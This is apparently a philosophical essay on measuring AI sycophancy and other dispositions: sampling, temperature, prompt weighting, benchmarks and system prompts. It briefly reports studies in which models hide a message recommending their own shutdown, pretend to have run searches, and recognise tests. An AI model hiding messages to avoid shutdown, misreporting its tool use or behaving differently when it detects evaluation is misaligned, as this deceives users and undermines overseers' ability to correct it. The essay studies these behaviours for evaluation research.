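How the system handles seeds seems to matter more for describing a chatbot than who wins this debate. If seeds are fresh and unrelated to the prompts, all sides can accept that about 14% of answers to the Great Wall prompt will probably agree with the user. If the system reuses one seed for every request, every user who sends that prompt in a new conversation will get the same answer, and 14% will be a poor estimate of the share it misleads.

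### Different answers without a draw

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it uses no random numbers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

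The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. Servers handle requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Another common explanation is that the many parts of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that this was not the main cause, because the calculations behind a model's scores give identical results when the server processes exactly the same requests.

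The company rewrote the calculations so that batch size did not affect the results, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips can also change the answers, and that in models that reason at length, a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

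This variation depends on the other requests the server is handling, so it comes from neither the weights nor a random draw. The server is deterministic given all its requests, but a single user can't see or control the others. Rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. For example, a model with a 0.5001 chance of agreeing could easily change its answer when the server got busy. On every prompt, the likelier of Model A's two tokens leads by at least 2.2 points, and Model B's leads by about 2.1, so rounding should almost never change their answers.

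### What the model would have answered

Suppose Model B agrees that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Would it also have agreed if the user had said that Sydney is the capital of Australia?

Beckers's simple answer, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, is to run the model on the other prompt. The chance that B would have agreed about Sydney is its ordinary chance of agreeing on that prompt, 10.8%, whatever it answered about the Great Wall.

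Beckers starts from a causal model in which chance is basic. The prompt causes the first token with a certain probability, the prompt and the first token together cause the second, and so on. The actual output shows only how each step turned out given its actual causes. Because the prompt is among the causes of every token, a different prompt would have changed the causes at every step, and the actual answer gives no information about what the answer would have been. If the counterfactual leaves the prompt unchanged, the answer also stays the same.

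This treats the draw as truly random, which Beckers calls the idealized interpretation. A literal interpretation would include the pseudo-random number generator. Suppose the seed is the date and time, and someone sent a prompt on Tuesday. On the literal interpretation, what the model would have said to a different prompt could depend on whether we also imagine the prompt being sent on Wednesday. Beckers takes this as a reason to prefer the idealized interpretation, because the day is irrelevant to the question.

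*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) presents a rival method. To find out what the model would have written if the text had been different, one changes the text and reuses the same random numbers. The method uses the Gumbel-max trick, in which the sampler adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

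Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the noise stays the same, the model goes on to mention lavender. With fresh noise, it might have thanked the user for asking. Reusing the original seed isn't enough, because sampling now starts at a later token and the random numbers no longer line up with the original positions. They therefore store the random number generator's state at each step.

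In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) infer which random numbers could have produced a text when nobody recorded them. They then use those numbers to work out what the text would have been if someone had altered the model's weights. Alterations aimed at one feature, such as gender, also changed unrelated parts of the text.

The two methods disagree completely for Model B. We again assume that one token settles the answer and that there are only two options. B's probabilities are the same on every prompt, so with the same noise it always gives the same kind of answer.

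| What happened | Imagined prompt | Chance of agreeing, fresh draw | Chance of agreeing, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| B agreed | Any other prompt | 10.8% | 100% |
| B contradicted | Any other prompt | 10.8% | 0% |
| A agreed on a bad prompt | An ordinary prompt | 2% | 2.2% |
| A agreed on a bad prompt | Another bad prompt | 90% | 100% |

The fixed-noise method pulls the imagined answer towards the actual one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that the method always raises the probability of the token that the model actually produced.

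A model's chances don't determine which noise mechanism is right. One sampler for B could draw a number between 0 and 1 and agree, on every prompt, if the number is below 0.108. Another could do the same for the Great Wall, but agree about Sydney if the number is *above* 0.892. Both give B a 10.8% chance of agreeing on each prompt, so counting answers could not distinguish them. But if B agreed about the Great Wall, then with the same number it would have agreed about Sydney under the first sampler and contradicted the user under the second. Beckers gives a general version of this problem, and both teams behind the rival method acknowledge it. They chose the Gumbel-max trick partly because other researchers had used it and partly because it keeps the imagined text close to the original.

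Beckers seems right about dispositions. If B would certainly have agreed about Sydney, that is because its sampler happens to reuse random numbers in a particular way, and we learn nothing about B's sycophancy from it. Fixed noise is still useful for changing one thing while keeping the luck the same. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), for example, uses it to generate versions of a student's writing that should earn a different score but otherwise stay close to the original.

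### The weights and the temperature

Changing the temperature can reverse which of two models is more sycophantic.

With only two tokens, dividing the scores by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. On a bad prompt, A's odds of agreeing are 9:1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 they are the square root of that, 3:1, so A agrees 75% of the time. On an ordinary prompt, the odds rise from 1:49 to 1:7, so A agrees 12.5% of the time. A's mean rate at a temperature of 2 is then 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.125, or about 18.8%.

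| Temperature | A on bad prompts | A on other prompts | A's mean rate | B's mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 75% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 25.8% |

Model A is about seven times as sycophantic as model B at a temperature of 0.5, but less sycophantic than B at a temperature of 2. Neither model's weights change between the two temperatures, which raises the question of whether the chancy disposition belongs to the weights alone or to the weights together with a sampling temperature.

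One answer is that the propensity belongs to the *deployed system*, including the sampler, its settings and any hidden instructions. This is what users deal with, and it fits Popper's view that propensities belong to whole arrangements. A company that raises the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes B more likely to mislead people. But if we talk only about systems, we can't explain why A and B differ. The same sampler can run both models at the same settings, so the difference must come from the weights. With standard software, the system would also include the server's traffic, which hardly anyone means to describe when they call a model sycophantic.

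Another answer is to *privilege one setting*, most naturally a temperature of 1. Developers usually train a model to predict text at this temperature, so training fits the probabilities at that setting. Where users can't choose another temperature, it is also the only one that matters to them.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that a temperature of 1 is special. Doubling every number in a model's last layer doubles every score it produces, so the altered model at a temperature of 2 behaves exactly like the original at 1. No one could tell which set of weights had the "natural" scale without knowing how the developers meant to use them.

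Developers' recommendations also vary. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) lists the recommended settings for Qwen3 models as a temperature of 0.6 with two cut-offs. One keeps only the 20 most likely tokens, and the other keeps only the most likely tokens until their combined probability passes 95%. At these settings, if the system applied the temperature before the cut-offs, Model A would agree on all 100 of its bad prompts and on no others, and Model B would never agree. Both models would then be entirely sure-fire, although both are chancy at a temperature of 1 without the cut-offs.

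The remaining answer is that the weights ground a family of chances, one for each combination of prompt and settings. Beckers similarly describes a language model as a family of probability distributions, but adds that different settings effectively give different models. With Suárez's indexed propensities, we don't need to posit a new model for each setting. The weights stay the same while the index changes, so both rows of figures for B, at 0.5 and at 2, are true of the same weights.

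The drawback is that "A is more sycophantic than B" may be neither true nor false until someone specifies the settings. That seems acceptable, since the same is true of many physical dispositions. One plastic might be more brittle than another in a freezer and less brittle in an oven, but we still treat brittleness as a property of the plastic. The family of rates also contains information that a single rate leaves out, such as the fact that B's sycophancy depends much more on temperature than A's does.

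So it seems best to say that the weights have the disposition and the settings are part of the circumstances in which it shows. A claim about a rate, such as 10.8%, is then always about the weights at certain settings. For a product with only one combination of settings, this is almost the same as a claim about the system.

### Asking a model to be random

A model can fail to behave randomly in the way a user wants even when its sampler works perfectly. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 and Gemini models to pick values at random, for example a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and repeated each request 1,024 times in separate runs. The models strongly preferred certain values, such as 7 and 42. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time it was asked to pick a number from 1 to 100. When Gemini models wrote multiple-choice questions, they put the correct answer at C far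 too often.

The order of the options also mattered. Given "left, right, up, down, fire", the models tended to choose "up". When "up" and "down" came first, they tended to choose "left" and "right". Raising the temperature very high brought the results somewhat closer to the target, but the results still failed statistical tests, and the models increasingly failed to put their answers in the requested format.

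The mismatch with the request comes from the model's probabilities, and none of this shows that the sampler draws badly. If a model gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.4, a good sampler will return 7 about 40% of the time.

In tests by Gu and colleagues, models followed a requested distribution much better when the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1. To choose a random digit, a model could divide that range into ten equal parts and report the digit for the part that contained the number. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for random digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for a bell curve. The models could therefore interpret the request correctly, but they lacked a source of randomness that they could apply to the choice, since the sampler picks tokens and not digits or actions. When they had to generate their own seeds, they produced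 some more often than others.

Letting the models write and run code helped less than one might expect. The code usually set no seed, and the environment apparently started from the same seed each time, so the "random" results repeated. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed largely fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but worked less reliably for the older Gemini models.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that extra training on simple mathematical distributions made 12 models better at producing the randomness a prompt asked for, even with kinds of distribution that the training had left out. A preference for 7 is therefore at least partly a fact about the weights. It is also a chancy disposition, with a request for a random digit as its stimulus. A developer probably could not produce a model like B just by telling an honest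 model to agree with 10.8% of false statements, because the model might well pick the same statements every time.

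## Which prompts count and how much each should weigh

The mean rate of 10.8% for Models A and B depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the temperature, because it counts the 1,000 prompts equally. If A's 100 bad prompts made up half of the false statements that users typed, A would agree with 46% of all the false statements, although the model had not changed. To say how sycophantic A is, one has to decide how much each prompt should count, or find a description that doesn't depend on those weights.

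### Counting every prompt equally

Counting every possible prompt once is the simplest approach, but it would give practically no weight to everything that people have ever typed into a chatbot. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. With 100,000 options for each of a million positions, there are 10^5,000,000 full-length prompts, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Only about one in 100,000 possible prompts is shorter than the limit, since each extra token multiplies the number of possibilities by 100,000. "The model agrees on most prompts" would therefore be a claim about how it responds to gibberish.

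If all token sequences count equally, nonsense prompts vastly outnumber sensible ones, even among prompts in which the user states something false. For example, a prompt that says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and then continues with 999,980 random tokens still meets that requirement. Equal weighting would also give models with different vocabularies different prompt distributions, because they split the same text into different tokens.

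If prompts can be of any length, there are infinitely many, and no ordinary probability distribution can give them all equal weight. The weights must add up to 1, but equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. This argument assumes countable additivity, the rule that the weight of an endless list of separate prompts is the sum of their individual weights. Easwaran defended the rule in 2013, and *Finite additivity, complete additivity, and the comparative principle* contests his arguments. Without the rule, each prompt could weigh zero while all of them together weighed 1, but that would not settle how much weight to give a group of prompts, such as all false statements about geography.

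Another approach is to list the prompts one after another and see what proportion the list settles down to. The trouble is that the result depends on the order. In the usual order of the whole numbers, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half are even. Now take one odd number, then two even ones, and repeat:

1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12, …

A list that repeats the pattern of one odd number followed by two even numbers (1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, ...) also contains every whole number exactly once, but the proportion of even numbers settles at two thirds. A list with nine even numbers for every odd one would give 90%. In the same way, if there are infinitely many false statements about jobs and infinitely many about geography, the proportion about jobs depends on the order in which the statements are listed.

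The cases in Manley and Wasserman's account are even harder to count. Vetter reports that they link each disposition to a non-denumerable infinity of "would" sentences, too many to fit in even an endless list. She cites their concerns about comparing proportions of cases when she warns that her own percentages, such as 70% for fragility, are only approximations.

Measuring the cases instead of counting them leads to a similar difficulty. Suppose a glass breaks whenever it falls from more than one metre, and we consider falls of up to two metres. The glass breaks at half of the possible heights but only 29% of the possible impact speeds, since it lands at about 4.4 metres per second after a one-metre fall and about 6.3 after a two-metre fall. Manley and Wasserman's later proposal to weight possible worlds by their chances doesn't help, because it determines how much each outcome counts within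 a case, such as each way an electron might curve. The laws of nature may also give some chance that a glass will fall from a certain height, but that chance depends on the people around the glass.

Turyn argues in *On dispositional masks* that a suitably large set of tests is enough, so we don't have to examine infinitely many cases. How large the set must be depends on the disposition. For example, it takes fewer throws to test a coin than a thousand-sided die. Evaluators of language models also have to work with finite sets, but a large set doesn't help if the prompts all cover the same subject.

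### Benchmarks and an artificial distribution

Anyone who compiles a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, also chooses a weighting, intentionally or not. If a sycophancy test contains 300 bad poems and 100 bad business plans, poems count three times as much as plans. A fixed set makes models easy to compare, but designers often pick prompts for being difficult or likely to cause failures, so the measured rate can be far from what users experience. Wording matters too. Angell and colleagues found that paraphrasing a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

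An artificial distribution of prompts has an explicit weighting. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, constructed one for their RareTrap method. To make a prompt, their program draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the space where a second model, the surrogate, represents its tokens. The program replaces each point with the nearest token, and the 40 tokens form the prompt. The same random numbers always produce the same prompt, so every prompt has a definite probability. Nothing in the procedure makes the prompts coherent, and few are likely to resemble anything a user would type.

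Eshra and colleagues looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for answers that consisted almost entirely of repetition. They used greedy decoding for ten open models, so a given prompt either produced the behaviour or didn't, and all the variation came from the prompts. In this situation the mean rate and the share of prompts are the same number. (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran with their providers' default sampling, so their results mix the two sources of variation.)

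Answers that reach 20,000 tokens can be rare, so RareTrap estimates their probability in stages. In the test on Qwen3-14B, the same model served as the surrogate. Of the first 1,000 prompts, 100 had answers of at least 440 tokens. The program varied those 100 to get 1,000 prompts with answers at least that long. The longest tenth of the new answers had at least 645 tokens, and the program varied their prompts in the same way. In the third set, 331 of the 1,000 answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or about 0.33%.

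The choice of surrogate made a large difference. The table gives the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

| Model tested | Itself as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Eshra and colleagues conclude that the probability is "a property of the target together with" the prompt distribution. In their view, changing the surrogate changes the quantity being measured, and there is no underlying failure rate that each surrogate measures more or less accurately. They also warn against reading the figures as estimates of what happens in real use.

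Hájek describes two ways to include an environment in a disposition. His example is a match that would light in his kitchen but not in a vacuum. We can add the environment to the stimulus, so that the match is disposed to light when struck *in the presence of oxygen*. Or we can add it to the object, so that the match and the kitchen together have the disposition, but then it is no longer a property of the match. Eshra and colleagues' wording is closer to the second option. The first option treats the prompt distribution like a temperature setting, and lets us say that Qwen3-14B itself has a 0.33% chance of running on when its prompt comes from a certain distribution.

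A prompt distribution is still an unusual sort of environment, because a prompt's probability doesn't affect how the model answers it. Oxygen, by contrast, affects what happens to a match, and temperature affects what a model does with a prompt. The distribution affects only how we average the model's chances across prompts, so the right distribution depends on what we want the average for.

### Expected use

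A company about to release a chatbot usually wants to know how often it will misbehave with actual users, so it makes sense to weight prompts by expected use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for this, called Deployment Simulation. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. A grading model then checked the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the rate in these answers as their forecast and checked it against real use after the release.

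The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time across all categories. For disallowed content, the only area where both methods gave forecasts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the Challenging Prompts. Across 60 category-release pairs, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

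The simulation did less well against a forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average, partly because many rates hardly moved. It also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

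The largest of these errors came mainly from differences between the simulated software and the real product. To test whether changes in what users asked also mattered, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer both old conversations and conversations from its own period. With everything else the same, the two sets gave rates that differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Past use therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to future use from one release to the next.

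Past traffic is a less reliable guide over longer periods. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Misbehaviour rates also varied while a single release was in use, often by more than they changed between releases, although updates to the system may explain some of this. Even OpenAI's own data left out business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The researchers therefore treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

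Realistic prompts also help because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When asked to classify records of its own behaviour, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real use. If recognising a test changes the model's answers, reweighting the test prompts won't correct the error, because the chance of each answer to those prompts is already unrepresentative of real use.

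The amount of use matters as well as the mix. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst prompts in a large deployment from a small test. They call p(x) a query's elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a sample of 100 queries will be roughly the level that 1% of all queries reach, and in a sample of 10,000 it will be roughly the level that 0.01% reach. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

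In a test of this approach, a Claude model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the experiments measured the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

These forecasts assume that deployment draws prompts from the same distribution as the test, only more of them. They also assume that the chances rise smoothly, which Model A's don't. Suppose A's bad prompts make up 1% of use. A test of 100 prompts would miss all of them about 37% of the time. Every chance in the test would then be 0.02, and no one could tell from the scores that the chance jumps to 0.9 on the bad prompts. Real models probably vary more gradually than A, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set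 may be too small to capture the extremes.

### Circumstances typical for a trait

If expected use fixed the weighting, two companies could run the same model and correctly report different degrees of sycophancy. Those reports would be fine for predicting complaints but odd as descriptions of the model. Alternatively, the trait could determine the weighting. Turyn adopts something like Justin Fisher's proposal that a disposition consists of a stimulus, a manifestation and the *auspicious circumstances* in which the two occur together. A television is disposed to break when dropped in ordinary household circumstances but not in those of a construction site. An interior designer who says it is disposed to break and a construction worker who denies this can therefore both be right.

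The typical circumstances for sycophancy are presumably those where the user would like the model to agree. A user who has just quit a job to sell a product that won't succeed has more at stake than one who is wrong about the Great Wall. If A's bad prompts all concern users' jobs, giving more weight to such circumstances would raise those prompts above a tenth of the total, and A would count as more sycophantic than B. This weighting seems closer to what people mean by "sycophancy" than an average over whatever users happen to type, and it doesn't depend on which company is running the model.

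Testers may mistake the circumstances in which models misbehave for typical ones. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily this can happen. The team built 11 simulated settings in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. Models almost never did so in the first versions, so the team changed the settings until the behaviour appeared. After this kind of adjustment, a high rate is partly a product of the search, and almost any further change is likely to lower it. Someone who then removed the threat of shutdown and saw the rate fall could wrongly conclude that the model had been protecting itself.

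To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each setting and randomly chosen models. They also studied how much the rate changes when one detail of a setting changes, instead of the rate itself. They varied 12 such factors independently, including the scenario's date and whether the model had a goal that conflicted with its users' goals, and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, conflicts between goals, instructions to act independently or to consult people, and explicit instructions not to do things people would disapprove of. The six factors that should matter to a strategic agent explained about as much of the behaviour as the other six, which shouldn't matter.

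The team measured effects by how much they changed the odds. A change from 1% to 2% and a change from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so they count as equal. Effects can then be compared across settings with very different base rates, but the prompts still need to be weighted. Suppose a user's insistence doubles the odds of agreement on every one of the 1,000 prompts. B's mean rate rises from 10.8% to 19.5%, but A's rises from 10.8% to only 13.0%, because most of A's agreements come from prompts where it already had a 90% chance of agreeing. And if insistence has a larger effect on some subjects than on others, its average effect depends on the mix of subjects.

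### Whether robustness marks a disposition of the model

If A's 100 bad prompts together have weight q, A's mean rate is 0.9 × q + 0.02 × (1 − q).

| Weight of A's 100 bad prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 46% | 10.8% |

Depending on the weighting, A is either much less sycophantic than B or much more. In general, if the weights change from w(x) to w′(x) without bringing in any new prompts, then

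change in mean rate = covariance of p(x) and w′(x) ÷ w(x)

where the covariance uses the old weights. It is positive if the model is more likely to agree on the prompts that gain weight. For B it is always zero, because p(x) is the same on every prompt.

There is some truth in the idea that B's rate belongs to the model itself, while A's belongs partly to its users. B's rate stays the same whichever of the 1,000 prompts are chosen, so the users can't be responsible for it. A's mean rate of 10.8% depends partly on how often people bring up certain subjects.

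A's 90% chance of agreeing on a bad prompt is as much a property of A as B's 10.8% is of B. An exact copy of A at the same settings would have the same chance on each prompt, whoever used it, so the whole pattern of chances is intrinsic by Lewis's standard. Robustness to reweighting seems to show that a disposition is *general*, but a specific disposition can belong to a model as much as a general one does.

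Full robustness is also too much to ask. By putting all the weight on a single prompt, one can make the mean rate equal to any of the model's chances, so only a model with the same chance everywhere would pass. A more reasonable test is to allow limited changes. Suppose that no prompt's weight may more than double or fall by more than half. A's rate could then range from 6.4% to 19.6%, which is wide but does rule out both near-perfect honesty and constant flattery. (B's own robustness holds only for these 1,000 prompts, and it might behave quite differently on others.)

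The stricter test makes more sense for claims that a model hardly ever does something, because a rare prompt's low weight doesn't make the harm to a user less serious. Eshra and colleagues hold that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every distribution of the kind they construct.

Comparisons between models can be more robust than the rates. Eshra and colleagues tested two recent models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, with the same two surrogates. Changing the surrogate reduced Qwen3.8-27B's rate of extreme repetition from about 5% to 0.09%, but Nemotron's rate was higher with both surrogates. Qwen3.8-27B had the higher rate of very long answers with both. This is only modest evidence, since both surrogates come from the Qwen family and one of the differences was small. The order can also reverse, as it does for models A and B, so it has to be checked in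 each case.

### System prompts as masks

Companies usually put a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see, before every conversation. Suppose a company tells Model B to correct users whenever they are wrong, and this lowers B's chance of agreement from 10.8% to 2% on every prompt. The instruction looks like a mask, such as bubble wrap around a glass, because it leaves B's weights unchanged. But in the usual examples the bubble wrap stops the glass from breaking at all, while the instruction only makes B less likely to agree.

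Turyn argues that a mask only has to make a disposition's manifestation less frequent or less severe. His example is a glass that breaks in 50% of falls without bubble wrap and in 20% with it. The wrapping still counts as a mask when the glass breaks anyway. On his analysis, roughly, something masks a disposition if its presence causes the object to show the disposition less than it otherwise would, while the object keeps the property responsible for the disposition. Turyn also distinguishes masking from bad luck. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails.

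The same distinction applies to B. It contradicts users 89% of the time even without the instruction, so a single contradiction is hardly any evidence of a mask. A tester would need to run the same prompts with and without the instruction. With 1,000 prompts, the expected number of agreements is 20 with the instruction and 108 without it. Explicit prohibitions had a strong effect in Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that instructions can work as masks in this sense.

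A glass is only occasionally wrapped in bubble wrap, but a system prompt may be present in every conversation. If the company weights cases by expected use, all of them include the instruction, and B's mean rate is 2%. On the proportion view, B might then not count as sycophantic at all. If the cases also cover other system prompts, as they should if surroundings are supposed to vary, B again counts as having the disposition. The two results apply to different objects. Turyn distinguishes a glass from the larger object made up of the glass and its wrapping, which is not disposed to break when dropped. Likewise, the company's product agrees 2% of the time, while the model inside it has a stronger tendency to agree that the instruction suppresses. Another company that licensed the model and wrote its own system prompt would need to know about that tendency.

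The right baseline for the instruction is less clear. A glass without bubble wrap is a natural baseline, but a chatbot without a system prompt may be quite unusual. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that assigned a model various fields and personalities, and measured how likely it was to choose power-seeking and other undesirable options in multiple-choice questions. None of those system prompts is obviously the model's normal condition. An instruction that lowers agreement compared with an empty system prompt might raise it compared with a stricter one, so it seems best to call a system prompt a mask only relative to a stated alternative.

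An instruction can also lower the chance of agreement on most prompts and still raise the mean rate. Suppose that telling Model A to be "accurate but supportive" halves its chance of agreement on the 900 ordinary prompts, from 2% to 1%, but raises it from 90% to 95% on the 100 bad ones. If every prompt has equal weight, A's mean rate falls from 10.8% to 10.4%, so the instruction slightly masks A's disposition to agree with false statements. If the bad prompts make up half of use, the mean rate rises from 46% to 48%, so the instruction doesn't mask the disposition. Describing the two groups of prompts separately avoids this dependence on the weighting. The instruction masks A's tendency to agree on ordinary prompts and strengthens its tendency to agree on the bad ones.

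## How strong a tendency must be before a model has a trait

At a temperature of 1, with the 1,000 prompts weighted equally, models A and B both agree with 10.8% of false statements. Whether that makes either of them sycophantic depends on how high the bar is. Philosophers and psychologists have put it above one half, above chance and, for some behaviour, close to zero, while others would rather have no bar at all. (Vetter had already complained that a "suitable" proportion could be almost anything.)

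### More often than not, or more often than chance

The obvious threshold for a trait is one half. It is convenient when there are two opposite behaviours, because a model cannot show both in more than half of its answers. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use it in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a study of the advice that models give. They count a model as leaning towards empathy on a question if it recommends the more empathetic of two actions in over half of its answers.

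One half seems far too high a threshold for sycophancy. A model that agreed with 49% of false statements would not count as sycophantic, although it would mislead its users nearly half the time they were wrong. Neither A nor B counts as sycophantic by this test, though A tends to agree on each of its 100 bad prompts.

John Doris's *Lack of Character* (2002) uses a different test, on which someone has a trait only if they show the relevant behaviour with a probability "markedly above chance" in conditions that ought to bring it out. Doris thinks few people pass this test for broad traits such as compassion. In one experiment he discusses, seminary students walked past a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, but only 10% of those in a hurry did. Doris concludes that people mostly have *local* traits, which are specific to narrow kinds of situation. For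 example, someone might be brave at sea with friends but not especially brave elsewhere.

Model A fits that description well, particularly if its bad prompts all concern users' jobs. It would then be sycophantic about jobs without being sycophantic in general. Model B has no local trait, because no group of prompts stands out.

The meaning of "chance" is less clear for a chatbot. If it means a coin toss between agreeing and contradicting, Doris's test is stricter than "more often than not". Random text would be a much lower baseline. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and gives every token the same probability. If its vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and only one counted as agreeing, UNIFORM would agree about once in 100,000 attempts. B agrees 10,800 times as often, which shows little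 more than that B writes English.

### Compared with other models

The behavior of other models is a more useful baseline. Hájek suggests that rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when provoked even if the chance of an attack is below one half, at least when we contrast them with more docile snakes. His more extreme example is a uranium-238 atom, which has zero chance of decaying at any exact moment. When we compare it with a stable gold atom, it still seems wrong to say that it has no disposition to decay at that moment. He admits that this example is easier to dispute. More generally, he holds that dispositions come in degrees, and that we can ascribe one to a thing when its degree is high enough.

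Van Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural kinds and dispositions*, analyse dispositions using generics, which are sentences such as "sugar dissolves in water" that describe a kind. On their analysis, a thing is disposed to behave in some way if it belongs to a natural kind whose members behave that way. For example, a mushroom is edible because it is a chanterelle and people don't die from eating chanterelles. They explain the generic by comparing the kind with alternatives and by citing its causal powers. Since generics allow exceptions, the probability of the behaviour can be well below 1.

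This suits language models in one respect, because every conversation with B runs the same weights, so B's conversations are more alike than the members of any species of snake. But "B agrees with false statements" still sounds odd when the rate is 10.8%, unless other models hardly ever do it.

A and B agree more than five times as often as usual if other models average 2%, but less often than usual if other models average 30%. In the first case, all of A's excess comes from its 100 bad prompts, since its rate on the rest is exactly 2%. The weights of A and B are the same in both cases, so "sycophantic" in this sense describes how a model compares with other models. B could lose the trait without changing at all if every other developer trained its models to flatter more. That is acceptable for someone choosing between products, but not for someone who wants to know how B will respond to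 them.

A comparison can also mislead when the whole class has the trait. B could be less sycophantic than most chatbots and still be sycophantic, just as an ordinary glass is less fragile than a champagne glass but still fragile.

### Rare but serious behaviour

People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it, but they reject "books are paperbacks", although most books are. In *Generics* (2008), the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that people accept the first sentence because carrying a dangerous virus is a striking property, one they want to be warned about. A few cases are enough for such properties, as long as the other members of the kind are also disposed to have them. Because this condition already refers to dispositions, using the account to define them would be circular. The account does explain why a weaker tendency might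 be enough for a trait when the behaviour is grave.

Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest that we may be concerned if a model uses a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, in even one situation.

This concern grows with the number of users. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of giving usable instructions for making a poison on each query, and users send it a million queries. The expected number of such answers is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one is about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. With a billion queries, the company should expect about 1,000 such answers. It would also struggle to rule out such a rate by testing, because it would need about three million harmless answers in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower.

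These numbers can justify a precaution. If the harm would be 1,000 times as great as the burden of the precaution, the precaution is worthwhile once the chance of harm passes one in 1,000. The numbers much less obviously justify ascribing a trait. Any model sampled without a cut-off has some tiny chance of producing almost anything, and calling all such models malicious would leave no word for a model that gave out poison recipes every day. It seems better to say that the *service* is dangerous at that scale. Leslie's own example is similar, since it can be true that mosquitoes carry the virus even though any given mosquito almost certainly doesn't.

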